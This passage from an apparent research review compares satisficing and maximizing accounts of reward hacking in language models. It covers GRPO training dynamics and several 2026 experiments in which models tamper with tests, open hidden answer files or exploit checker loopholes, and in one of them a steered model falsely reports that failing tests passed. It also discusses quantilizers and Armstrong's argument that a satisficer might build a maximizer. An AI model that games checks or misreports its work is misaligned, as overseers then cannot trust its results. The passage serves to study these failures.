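GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which speeds up the drift toward gaming most when honest work almost always succeeds. While gaming is rare, raising the honest success rate from 90% to 99% cuts the drift to a tenth of its earlier rate with plain averages, but only to about 30% with GRPO and large groups. Good honest performance therefore protects less against gaming under GRPO than under plain averages.

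### Why reward stops rising

Reward can level off for several reasons besides slow drift, and the training record often helps to tell them apart.

| Cause of the plateau | What the training record looks like | What happens if a sure way of gaming exists |
|---|---|---|
| Reward ceiling | nearly every group is all correct | nothing, since honest answers already earn as much |
| Failed exploration | many groups are all wrong | the policy takes it up once it happens to try it |
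| Penalty for leaving the starting policy | groups stay mixed, and reward rises if the trainer weakens the penalty | the policy takes it up until the penalty outweighs the gain |
| Limited capacity | groups stay mixed, and a larger network levels off higher | the policy takes it up if the network can learn it |

Failed exploration is common. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight answers in a group will be wrong about two-thirds of the time, and the model learns nothing from those groups. Bay and Yearick estimate from recorded success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of eight would be all right or all wrong. Getting 95% of the learning signal of a very large group takes 69 answers at a 5% success rate and 11 at a 50% success rate.

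The penalty deserves a closer look, because it makes a policy stop short of a better-paid action while training continues. Trainers often subtract a multiple $\beta$ of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy, usually the one it started from. In the two-action example, the policy then settles where

$$\log\frac{h}{1-h} = \log\frac{h_0}{1-h_0} + \frac{1-p}{\beta},$$

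with $h_0$ the starting probability of gaming. With $h_0$ at 1%, $p$ at 0.9 and $\beta$ at 0.1, gaming stops at 2.7%. This looks like contentment with honest work. But the resting point depends on the *difference* between what gaming and honest work earn, and not on how much honest work earns. If the trainer adds 10 to every reward, the policy stays where it is. If honest success falls to 50%, gaming rises to 60%, and it would rise by just as much if honest work still earned 0.9 and gaming began to earn 1.4. A satisficing agent that considered honest work first would ignore the second of these changes.

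### A model of the plateau

Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, treat the plateau as a point of balance. In their account, average reward approaches the plateau as a weight on a damped spring comes to rest. The penalty for leaving the reference policy sets the strength of the spring, and momentum in the training algorithm supplies the weight. Group size affects only the noise. In the simplest case, reward at time $t$ is

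$$R(t) = R_\infty - (R_\infty - R_0)(1+\omega t)\,e^{-\omega t},$$

where $R_0$ is the starting reward, $R_\infty$ the plateau and $\omega$ the speed of approach. Reward rises slowly at first, fastest at $t = 1/\omega$, when it has covered 26% of the distance, and by $5/\omega$ it has covered 96%.

Ghosh and colleagues trained three language models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, using groups of 4 and 16 answers and two random seeds. The formula fitted the training reward well, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.91 in every case, and the plateau hardly changed with group size. The good fit is only limited support for the formula, because they chose its three constants to fit each curve and many S-shaped formulas would fit a smooth rise to a plateau. In a stricter test, on a small artificial policy with eight possible answers, they measured the spring's strength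 in one run and used it to predict when reward would start to oscillate around the plateau in others. The prediction held well for small step sizes.

The model also reduces a policy to its average reward. An honest policy and a gaming policy that both earn 0.9 are identical in the model, so a good fit can't show whether a plateau comes from honest work or gaming.

Ghosh and colleagues compared reward on training problems with reward on problems held out from training, expressing each as a share of its total rise from start to plateau. They read a lag in held-out reward as a sign of reward hacking. With groups of 4, held-out reward lagged in two of the three models, those with 4 billion and 7 billion parameters. In the smallest model, trained with groups of 16, the two measures stayed close for most of the run.

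A lag of this kind need not be gaming. The same checker scored the held-out answers, so a trick that worked in training would probably work there too and leave no lag. A model that had only memorised features of its training problems would lag without gaming anything. The estimates for groups of 4 were also shaky, because the formula fitted held-out reward poorly, with an $R^2$ of about 0.55 to 0.69. The 7-billion-parameter model, one of the two under suspicion, improved on a separate set of school problems from 26% to 40% correct with groups of 4, but only to 31% with groups of 16.

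Their other checks are more useful for interpreting a plateau. They recorded the share of prompts on which every answer earned the same reward, and in the 7-billion-parameter model that share grew substantially during training. Part of that model's plateau may therefore reflect a lost training signal, which a reward curve alone would not show.

### A flat proxy and a falling true reward

An experiment with a deliberate loophole shows the difference between a reward plateau and satisficing more directly. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 24,379 mathematics problems, using GRPO-style groups of eight answers. The training prompts contained a loophole that earned the reward without a real solution. The researchers measured true reward separately, with the loophole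 removed.

Under ordinary training, the proxy reward levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps. True reward peaked at 0.505, fell to 0.190 after one pass through the training problems, and reached zero after two. If the reported batch settings count individual answers, one pass takes about 95 steps, so the fall from 0.190 to zero happened after the proxy reward had levelled off. By then the model could no longer solve problems even when there was no loophole.

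The trained policy kept changing in a direction that barely showed in its reward curve, whereas a satisficing agent content with a reward of 0.9 would have had no reason to keep changing. Deng and colleagues used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, which would be far too weak to restrain gaming in the two-action example.

Two existing methods for smoothing training slowed the loss of true reward, but it still fell to zero with both. Deng and colleagues did better by first training the model briefly on clean examples, then restricting reinforcement learning to the main directions in which that training had changed the network. With five such directions, true reward was still 0.529 after two passes, but with only one, the proxy reward did not reach 0.9 within 400 steps. The restriction in effect limits the network's capacity on purpose, which makes the loophole harder to learn.

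They describe the work as preliminary, and it covers one model and one kind of loophole. They built the loophole in, so the experiment can't show how often loopholes occur in ordinary training. It does show that a proxy reward can stay flat while a policy gets steadily worse at its task.

### What a frozen policy keeps

When training ends, the developer freezes the network's parameters and deploys the policy without the reward, the baseline, the within-group comparison or the KL penalty, which are all part of the training program. Bay and Yearick likewise note that GRPO's repeated answers are part of training, not of a user's conversation with the model. The policy keeps what it has learned to do in each situation, but it need not keep any standard for judging the result.

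Suppose a developer freezes the policy in the capped-reward example at time 270, when it games in 2.1% of attempts. The task then becomes harder, and honest work succeeds only 30% of the time. The frozen policy still games in 2.1% of attempts, whereas an agent with an aspiration of 0.8 would find honest work unsatisfactory and switch to gaming. A real language model can read the task in its prompt, so its behaviour may well depend on difficulty, but only in ways that its training or the prompt has produced.

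The frozen policy can still reasonably be called a satisficer. It works honestly 98% of the time although gaming would score higher, and an agent that had found honest work first and stopped there would look the same to an observer. Simon's theory is about a procedure, but economists can usually observe only choices. Language models also work through tasks in many steps. A model that writes a program, runs the tests and submits the first version that passes is literally following Simon's stopping rule, with passing the tests as its aspiration. Training that gave a reward of 1 for a pass and nothing extra for better code could easily have taught it to do this.

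The label "satisficing" is a poor predictor of a policy's behavior outside the situation where it was applied. The policies frozen at times 270 and 665 come from the same training on the same reward, yet the later one games the reward in 95% of attempts. Honest work was no less rewarding at 665 than at 270. The policies differ because the developer stopped training at different times. If the developer resumed training the earlier policy, it would drift towards gaming, whereas an agent satisfied with honest work would not.

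The plateau also has little to do with the model's stopping rule within a task. A model that always submits its first passing program may plateau at an average reward of 0.6 because the remaining problems are too hard for it, or at 1 because it has learned to exploit the tests. As with people who have reached their goals, the test for an aspiration level is whether the model still cheats for a higher score once it has an honest result that passes.

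## Whether language models game more when honest success is out of reach

A satisficing language model should game a measure mainly when its honest work falls short. Several experiments from 2026 gave models tasks that were hard or impossible to do honestly but possible to game, and gaming rose in most of the experiments. This fits the prediction, but an agent that simply wants a higher score would often do the same.

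### Three explanations that look alike

Suppose a task is scored pass or fail, and an honest attempt passes with probability $p$. Gaming always passes but carries a cost $c$, which could be the risk of a penalty or a reluctance that the model acquired in training. A maximizing agent games when

$$1 - c > p .$$

A satisficing agent that considers honest work first will game when the honest success rate $p$ is below its aspiration level $A$ and gaming meets that level. If $c$ is 0.3 and $A$ is 0.7, both agents start gaming when $p$ falls below 70%. An experimenter who only makes the task harder will see the same rise in gaming from both.

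Gaming could also be a habit that models learned in training for certain situations, regardless of the reward it earns now. If those situations included hard tasks, gaming will again increase with task difficulty.

| Change in the experiment | Aspiration | Maximization | Learned habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work succeeds less often | more gaming | more gaming | more gaming if training linked it to failure |
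| Honest work is good enough, but gaming scores higher | no gaming | gaming | gaming if the task resembles those in training |
| A penalty for gaming becomes more likely | no change until gaming is no longer good enough | less gaming | little change |
| Same task and honest success rate, different training | same, unless aspirations differ | same, unless reluctance differs | different |

Most of these experiments test models that have finished training and receive no reward during the test, so "payoff" here means whatever the prompt and earlier training lead the model to pursue.

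### Harder tasks

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted ways to cheat in text versions of well-known games, such as a hidden file containing the answer, and used software to record each use. Five models played Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle at five levels of difficulty, ten times for each combination. For most models and games, cheating rose steadily with difficulty. Harder versions of the two puzzles need more moves, which may also give a model more time to find the planted files. But Roth and colleagues made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, so longer games can't be the whole explanation.

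Comparing models gives only modest evidence against the aspiration explanation. In the full benchmark, twelve models played 21 games in runs of three. If poor honest results caused gaming, the weakest players should have gamed the most. Gemma-4-31B won 39.6% of the games it played honestly, the lowest share of any model, yet it gamed in 9% of its runs. GLM-5.1 won 56.9% and gamed in 25.9%. However, weak players may also be bad at finding the shortcut, which would lower their gaming rates even if poor results made them more inclined to game.

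Roth and colleagues told some models that they would be punished for losing or replaced if they failed. This made little difference to how much most models gamed, and the Claude and Gemini models gamed less. Under both the aspiration and the maximizing explanations, the threats should have increased gaming, by raising either the result a model would settle for or the value of winning.

Three models also played ten games of Wordle in a row with a memory of earlier games. They often played several games before finding the shortcut, but a model that had used it once almost always used it again. An agent whose aspiration rises after one attempt at gaming would behave this way, because honest work would no longer satisfy it. So would a maximizing agent that had just learned that the shortcut works, or a model that tends to repeat what it has already done. An experimenter could test for habit by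 making the later games so easy that honest play always wins, since only habit would then explain continued gaming.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found a similar link with difficulty in real software projects. Nine models each attempted 20 repair tasks three times. Most of the tasks were chosen because models solved them only some of the time. Models usually tried to solve the problem first and looked for an existing answer when they got stuck. They tended to look first in places an engineer might legitimately check and then further away, much as Cyert and March's firms search close to a problem before searching widely. Models looked for existing answers mostly on the harder tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 essentially never did.

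Gui had removed the answers from the environment, so none of the searches could succeed. He argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that did leak the answers. That is plausible, but the models couldn't know in advance that the search was futile, and looking takes little effort, so a maximizing agent might look too. Gui did not examine how the models were trained or statistically test the link with difficulty, so the experiment suggests habit but doesn't rule out other explanations.

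### What changes during a run that is going badly

While these experiments compare easy tasks with hard ones, *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) followed models through individual attempts. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers had models write stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or recovering lost data, none of which involved gaming. They then compared the activations for stories in which the task went badly with those for stories in which it went well. The average difference gave them a direction in the activations that they could use to measure how badly a task was going.

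The models then attempted coding tasks with contradictory tests, which no honest solution could pass. In the ten turns before Qwen3.6-27B first tampered with a test, the signal rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of the activations. In runs without gaming, it rose by only 0.2 percentage points over a comparable period. After the model gamed a task, the signal fell nearly to its level on solvable tasks, but it stayed high in runs that kept failing.

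We would expect this from an agent that was dissatisfied until it got an acceptable result. We would also expect it if the signal reflected the model's estimate of its chance of succeeding honestly, which a maximizing agent would compare with the payoff from gaming. Neither agent has anything left to gain after passing a pass-or-fail test.

Changing the signal gives stronger evidence than observing it. On one task, subtracting a moderate amount of the signal from Qwen's activations lowered its rate of gaming from 97% of attempts to 39%. On another task, adding the same amount raised the rate from 41% to 87%. Shifting the activations by the same amount in a random direction left the rate on the first task unchanged.

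The model recognised that the tests were impossible just as often whether the signal was reduced or increased. With the signal reduced, it kept submitting honest fixes, often until it ran out of attempts, and with the signal increased, it gave up on them sooner. So the change in gaming did not come from a change in the model's estimate of its chances, which is hard to explain if the model is simply maximizing. A lower aspiration doesn't seem to explain it either, since a model with a lower aspiration would have stopped and reported the problem. The signal seems to affect how long the model keeps looking for an honest solution before it considers a forbidden one.

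No particular level of the signal triggered gaming. In 73% of the runs without gaming, the signal at some point reached the level at which gaming occurred in other runs. A rise within a run was more informative about gaming than the signal's level, a pattern closer to a moving aspiration than to a fixed one.

The results varied between models. Gemma-4-31B showed a weaker version of the rise, and steering changed its gaming in the expected direction. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal was high in all failing runs, whether or not the model gamed. Subtracting it reduced gaming from 18.7% to 4%, but adding it had no clear effect. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues note that their interventions were about ten times larger than the natural rise, so the signal probably accounts for only part of the gaming that occurs without intervention.

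With a much larger subtraction, Qwen stopped gaming altogether, but in 13 of 20 attempts it repeatedly reported that a failing test had passed. An agent that mistakes failure for success has no reason to game or to fix its work.

### Pressure on impossible tasks

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested preregistered hypotheses about whether pressure increases gaming. They wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the written specification. They told the models to follow the specification, not to edit the tests, and that a task would be accepted when all its tests passed. A model gamed if it edited the tests or wrote code to satisfy the contradictory one. Five models did every task under three conditions: no pressure, a history of repeated failure, and a threat of shutdown. Half of the attempts also included a note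 that a human auditor would review every change.

Pressure multiplied the odds of gaming by 1.76, which would raise a 50% rate to 64%. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.01 to 3.07, and the p-value was 0.093 after the correction for multiple tests that Ozer and Nti had registered, so they did not confirm the hypothesis by their own standard.

Ozer and Nti also looked at the two kinds of pressure separately. Among the three models that gamed, repeated failure raised the rate from 68% to 86%, while the threat of shutdown barely changed it (67%). Roth and colleagues' models also responded little to threats. If both results hold up, a record of failure affects gaming more than high stakes do, as the aspiration explanation would suggest. But Ozer and Nti had not planned this analysis before seeing the data, and they did not correct it for multiple tests.

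The experiment also can't show what happens when honest success is within reach, because it was out of reach in every attempt. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) uses a similar design. Some of its tasks have no plan that satisfies both the user and the safety rules, so the right response is to refuse. In a preliminary test with solvable travel-planning tasks, models met fewer of the constraints when the tasks were made longer or the tools less reliable. The models may have given up on the constraints because they were struggling, but they may equally have lost track of them.

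The auditor's note is a better test of maximization because it makes a penalty seem more likely without changing the task. The table includes two models that Ozer and Nti added after the registered experiment.

| Model | Gamed without the note | Gamed with the note |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
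| Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 responded as maximizing agents would, but the other models did not. The registered test, which covered only the original five models, found no reliable effect of the note.

Ozer and Nti then added a single instruction. If a test contradicted the specification, the models were to leave it failing and explain the conflict, which would count as an acceptable outcome. The seven models made 280 attempts with this instruction and gamed in none of them. In the matching attempts without it, the five models that gamed did so 88% of the time.

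A satisficing agent would respond this way, because the instruction makes the honest result good enough. But the instruction also forbids the shortcut, and any obedient agent would comply. An experimenter could separate these explanations by telling some models only that an honest report is acceptable and others only that the shortcut is forbidden. Roth and colleagues tested a prohibition alone, which reduced gaming in their games but did not eliminate it. That is a hint that offering an acceptable honest outcome mattered, though the tasks and models were different.

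### Shortcuts that nobody needed

A test that separates aspiration-level behavior from maximization must give the agent an honest option that works and a shortcut that scores higher. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this with prediction tasks built from synthetic data. In two of the three kinds of task, an honest agent could learn a real pattern and predict fairly well. A shortcut, such as looking up near-copies of the test cases in the training data, raised the public score further but failed on data the agent never saw. In the third kind, the labels were random, so no honest method could do better than chance.

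Prasad and colleagues found that seven agents gamed in 82.5% and 72.5% of runs on the tasks with a real pattern, but in 16.3% of runs on the task with random labels. If the agents had gamed because they could not succeed honestly, gaming should have been most common with the random labels. This is the best evidence in these studies that models game even when they could do reasonably well honestly.

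The comparison has some weaknesses, though. When the data had a real pattern, the shortcuts could pass for ordinary data analysis, while inflating the score on random labels usually meant misusing answers that the instructions had put off limits. Agents often read those answers, but the language models judging the runs did not count this as gaming if the final solution didn't use them. The two judges also agreed less on this task than on the others, with one finding gaming in 11.7% of runs and the other in 21%.

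The instructions matter even more for the aspiration explanation because they told agents to get the lowest error they could and keep experimenting until time ran out, so no score counted as enough. A fairer test would set a target that honest work can reach, give credit for exceeding it, and check whether the agent still takes the shortcut after reaching the target.

Across all three tasks combined, gaming fell from 70.7% with 100 rows of data to 47.9% with 100,000, but it did not fall on the task where agents gamed most. Prasad and colleagues suggest that more data makes the honest pattern easier to learn, which would fit both aspiration and maximization. With 100 rows, an agent has only 80 training rows to learn how 50 features affect the outcome. But more data can also make gaming less rewarding. On the task with random labels, the accuracy of a random guess varies by about 11 percentage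 points on 20 test rows and by about 0.4 points on 20,000, so trying many guesses and keeping the best gains much less with more data.

Before building the benchmark, Prasad and colleagues tried to provoke gaming in an existing research pipeline. They told agents that a funding demonstration depended on the results, reduced the computing budget, or set targets that the agents couldn't reach. An unreachable target should push a satisficing agent to search for other options, but none of these runs produced clear gaming. There were only a few runs, and the researchers think the pipeline's strict experimental procedure helped prevent gaming.

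### When training teaches gaming

Researchers can best test the habit explanation when they control the model's training. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic puzzle in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target but can also tamper with the files that check its answer. The proxy reward depended on whether the checker reported a pass, and the researchers separately calculated whether the answer was right.

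They first trained eight models with this proxy reward and no other preparation. Only two learned to game, and the other six got better at the puzzle. If training reliably found the highest-scoring behaviour, more of them should have gamed, unless they hardly ever tried it, like the capped-reward policy that starts out almost never gaming.

Khalifa and colleagues then gave the resistant models about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model before starting reinforcement learning. About 1.2% of the examples involved gaming. Most of the larger models then learned to game, though Llama-3.1-8B still did not. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B gamed in over 96% of attempts in the final evaluation. Among smaller models, Llama-3.2-3B gamed less than 20% of the time. When the researchers instead gave it sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% involved gaming, it reached about 80% with each. The share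 of gaming examples seems to have mattered more than their number, since the 5% set contained only 100 of them, fewer than the original set.

The examples also influenced how models gamed. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen them, almost always tampered with the checker. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to game without them, changed the puzzle to one it could solve. Neither aspiration nor maximization alone easily explains this difference, since both methods earn full marks.

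Some models turned to gaming after their true reward had levelled off, as the aspiration explanation predicts. Others had been solving puzzles correctly but switched to gaming. A satisficing agent would keep an honest method that was good enough, although the honest methods here may not have been reliable enough. Reinforcement learning can produce both patterns without an aspiration level, because gaming scores higher than honest work that sometimes fails.

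A habit learned from the worked examples can also look like an aspiration. The stronger model that produced the examples gamed when it could not find a correct solution, and a model that learned from them may have learned to do the same. It would then game more on harder problems without ever comparing its results with a standard.

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) studied what remains of a gaming habit when the reward changes. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model using a checker with three loopholes. The share of its programs that passed a full set of tests rose to 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%, while gaming rose to about 65%. Sustained gaming, meaning a rate of at least 25%, began around step 164.

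At step 180, when the model gamed in 40% of attempts, the researchers made several copies and continued training each with a different reward. In three of the copies they closed two of the three loopholes, and 60 steps later those copies were using the remaining one in 49% to 61% of attempts. If the gaming had been a rigid habit, the copies would have kept trying the closed loopholes, so the gaming was following the reward, as a maximizing explanation predicts.

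Another copy received the true reward. Gaming fell to 3%, and honest success recovered towards its earlier peak of 49%. When the researchers restored the flawed checker after 80 steps, sustained gaming returned within 22 steps. They contrast this with the 164 steps it took from the start of training. A fairer comparison is with the 64 steps between the model's honest peak and its first sustained gaming, because the model was about as good at honest work at that peak as when the flawed checker was restored. By that comparison, gaming still came back about three times as fast.

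A learned tendency to game would explain this, but an aspiration that had adjusted to honest results during those 80 steps would not. When Beigi and colleagues asked this copy about fixed examples of gaming, it could still usually recognise that a program was wrong, predict that the checker would accept it, and explain why. Training with the true reward had mostly stopped the model from using the loopholes without removing what it had learned about them. The copy also still gamed in about 3% of attempts, which the restored checker could reward, so the habit and the incentive probably reinforced each other.

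### The same model on different tasks

Four models appear in both BAITBENCH and the games benchmark. If each had a fixed aspiration level or a fixed reluctance to game, the models that gamed most in one benchmark should also game most in the other.

| Model | Gamed in BAITBENCH | Gamed in the games benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.4% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 8.5% |
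| Kimi K2.5 | 20.8% | 19.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 gamed the most of the four models in BAITBENCH, but in the games it gamed much less than Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kimi's rate in BAITBENCH was low partly because it logged no experiments in some runs. In the rest, it gamed 46.8% of the time. Most of the shortcuts in BAITBENCH resembled legitimate analysis, whereas cheating in the games usually required opening a hidden file or exploiting a bug.

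Models may therefore differ mainly in which actions they treat as allowed, before any comparison of payoffs. Results from Gemma-4-31B provide some support for this. Steering it with the "going badly" signal changed how often it tampered with tests it knew were off limits, but had no effect on a task whose instructions did not say clearly whether it could use a competitor's work.

Asking a model about shortcuts is a poor way to find out whether it will take them. Before their coding experiment, Ozer and Nti gave each model 200 workplace dilemmas, some as role-play in which the model was to imagine having human impulses. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 never chose the shortcut in the dilemmas, but they went on to game in 86% and 69% of the impossible coding tasks, respectively. The two Claude models never chose the shortcut in the dilemmas and never gamed in the coding tasks.

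## Learning algorithms designed to aim for enough

Ordinary policy-gradient training sets no reward level at which a policy stops improving, so a trained model that behaves like a satisficer does so by accident. Some researchers have instead designed systems to settle for enough. The simplest such system accepts any plan whose expected score reaches a set threshold.

### Why a satisficer might build a maximizer

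In 2011 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that satisficing offers little protection if a system can rewrite itself or build other systems. A maximizer of the same score would do at least as well by that score as the satisficer. So if the satisficer can reach its threshold by its own efforts, it can also reach it by turning itself into a maximizer. If the task is complicated and the conversion is simple, conversion may be the easier plan to find.

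Armstrong's argument shows that a satisficer has no reason to avoid building a maximizer, not that it will build one. Its choice depends on search order, as it does with gaming. A satisficer that considers honest work first and finds it good enough stops there. But the designer would have to control the search order, and in some cases building a maximizer is the only way for the satisficer to reach its threshold.

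A reader of Armstrong's argument found such a case. In a version with different numbers, an agent wants an expected payoff of at least 6. A coin toss gives it 4 on tails, and on heads it can take 6 at once or wait for 8. A satisficer would take the 6, so its expected payoff before the toss is only 5. A maximizer would wait for the 8, so its expected payoff is 6. The agent can therefore meet its aspiration only by becoming a maximizer or by committing in advance to wait, which is equivalent here.

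Another suggestion is to cap the score itself. With a threshold of 9 on the *expected* score, a system would accept a one-in-a-million chance of scoring 10 million, which averages 10. If every score above 9 counts as 9, the expected score of that gamble is almost zero. But the system still maximizes the capped score, so it will take any action that makes reaching 9 slightly more certain. In the earlier example of a policy rewarded with 1 for a pass, a cap didn't prevent gaming, because gaming passed more reliably than honest work.

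### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizers limit how far a system can depart from behaviour its designer trusts. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution, which might give each action the probability that a person would take it. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, weighting each action by its trusted probability. If $q$ is 1, it imitates the trusted distribution. As $q$ shrinks, it approaches a maximizer restricted to actions that the trusted distribution includes.

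MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, calls quantilization a formal version of satisficing. However, a quantilizer judges actions by their rank rather than by whether they reach a set score. If every action's score rose by the same amount, a satisficer with a fixed aspiration might accept actions it had rejected before, but a quantilizer would choose as before.

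Write $\gamma(a)$ for the trusted probability of action $a$ and $Q_q(a)$ for the quantilizer's. Picking from the top fraction $q$ can multiply an action's probability by at most $1/q$. If each action has a hidden cost $c(a)$ that is never negative, then

$$E_{Q_q}[c] = \sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,E_\gamma[c].$$

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore causes at most 10 times as much harm on average as sampling from the trusted distribution would, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much.

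How reassuring this is depends on how common gaming is among the trusted actions. Suppose 2% of those actions are gaming and they score highest. They then make up 20% of the top 10%, so a 0.1-quantilizer games 20% of the time. With $q = 0.02$, the top fraction contains only gaming, so the quantilizer games every time.

The example with four actions shows what the designer gains in return. Suppose trusted people idle 18% of the time, work 50%, work hard 30% and game 2%. As before, the measured success rates are 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.95, and an honest success is worth 12. The system is a machine, so the designer pays no bonus.

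| $q$ | Share of gaming | Measured success rate | Value to the designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 62.5% | 7.3 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 79.4% | 9.1 |
| 0.32 | 6% | 90.3% | 10.1 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 91.0% | 8.6 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 95.0% | 0 |

The designer does best with $q = 0.32$, which keeps all the hard work and leaves out ordinary work and idling. But the designer can't find this value from the measure, because the measure keeps improving as $q$ falls.

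Taylor also showed that quantilization achieves the highest expected score of any rule with this kind of guarantee. To keep the expected cost to at most $1/q$ times the trusted cost, whatever the hidden costs are, a rule must not make any action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. The quantilizer raises the probability of the highest-scoring actions to exactly that limit.

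The KL penalty that trainers use to keep a policy near its starting point doesn't cap how much gaming can increase as its reward grows. In the earlier example, gaming rose from 1% to 2.7% under the penalty when it earned 0.1 more than honest work. If gaming earned 1 more, it would rise to 99.6% under the same penalty. A 0.1-quantilizer starting from the same 1% would never exceed 10%, however much gaming earned.

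The limit also provides a reply to Armstrong. MIRI pointed out in its announcement that maximizing may be a good way to satisfice but is not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If trusted people would hand a task to a maximizer one time in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer will do so at most one time in 10,000. This requires the designer to have a distribution in which such actions are rare.

### Where the guarantee weakens

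According to MIRI, Taylor also cautions that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

Applying a quantilizer at every step can be a problem because the limits for each step multiply. Suppose gaming takes two steps, such as finding a hidden file and then copying the answer from it, and trusted people take each step 5% of the time. They take both 0.25% of the time. If both steps rank highest, a system that applies a 0.1-quantilizer at each step takes each one half the time, and so games in 25% of attempts. That is 100 times the trusted rate, whereas a single 0.1-quantilizer can make an action at most 10 times as likely. The designer can avoid this by quantilizing over whole plans, though there are far more plans than actions. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to decisions with many steps.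 It gives an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially, so the problem is not qualitatively harder than ordinary optimization.

It is also not obvious how to build a quantilizer from a large neural network. In a discussion of risk-averse AI published by the research organisation Forethought, one contributor called training a quantilizer an open problem. A designer can approximate one without further training by taking ten samples from a trusted model and keeping the highest-scoring one, which makes no answer more than ten times as likely as before. If 2% of the model's answers game the score and those answers score highest, this method picks one 18% of the time, compared with 20% for a 0.1-quantilizer. Producing ten samples takes ten times as much computation as producing one, and the method can't find answers that the trusted model would almost never produce.

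### A test against gaming

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with faulty proxy rewards. In the first, a car had to climb out of a valley as quickly as possible, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In the second, a one-legged robot had to hop forward without falling, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which a player can score without limit by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey counted this as a failure.

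Carey collected between 380 and about 3,800 recordings of people doing each task. He ranked the recordings by proxy reward and trained networks to imitate the top fraction $q$, with $q$ between 0.01 and 0.5. He compared these networks with one that imitated all the recordings and with a reinforcement-learning agent that maximized the proxy.

The maximizer gamed the proxy in all three tasks, and the quantilizers had better true performance each time. In the hopping task, the quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ did much better than the imitator, but those with larger values of $q$ did little better. In the car and pinball tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines, but the quantilizers consistently outperformed only the maximizer.

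Carey also identified conditions under which no rule has a better guarantee on average true reward than a quantilizer. He treated true reward as the proxy reward plus a hidden part that is never positive and averages at least $-k$ in the recordings. Under these conditions, a quantilizer's average true reward is at least its average proxy reward minus $k/q$.

The guarantee fails if the proxy can also overlook benefits. Suppose half the trusted actions have a hidden benefit of 10 and the other half a hidden loss of 10. If the proxy ranks the harmful half higher, a 0.5-quantilizer loses 10 every time, while an imitator averages zero. Only the pinball task met the condition for the guarantee, yet quantilization did best in the hopping task. One possible reason is sample size, since a 0.01-quantilizer could learn from only about four of the pinball games. Another is that the guarantee applies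 to an exact quantilizer, and Carey's networks only approximated one.

### Aiming for an exact return

A different reply to Armstrong is to count overshooting as a failure. In 2023 Clément Dumas, working with Jobst Heitzig, adapted a standard learning method to do this. An ordinary satisficer told to pick 100 apples succeeds if it picks 100 or more. Their agent aims to pick 100 on average, so a maximizer that picks as many as it can would not fulfil that aspiration.

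Q-learning estimates the total future reward, or *Q-value*, of each action in each situation. The standard version chooses the action with the highest Q-value. An aspiration-based version looks for an action whose Q-value equals the aspiration. If there is none, it takes the nearest action above and the nearest below, and chooses randomly between them with probabilities that make the average Q-value equal the aspiration.

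With the four actions above and an aspiration of 0.8 on measured success, this agent works hard two-thirds of the time and works normally the rest. It starts gaming only if the aspiration is above 0.9. At 0.92, it games 40% of the time and otherwise works hard. Its choice no longer depends on search order, but it does depend on how the available tricks score. If a low-effort trick registered a success exactly 80% of the time, an agent with an aspiration of 0.8 would use it every time.

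In a task with many steps, the agent has to revise its aspiration as it collects rewards. One method is to subtract each reward from the aspiration and aim for the remainder, but this can fail when rewards are random. Suppose the aspiration is 11, and the first step is equally likely to give 15 with no further reward or 1 followed by a choice between 4 and 9. If the agent gets 15, it has already overshot. If it gets 1, it needs another 10, so it takes the 9. Its total averages 12.5, which is above the aspiration.

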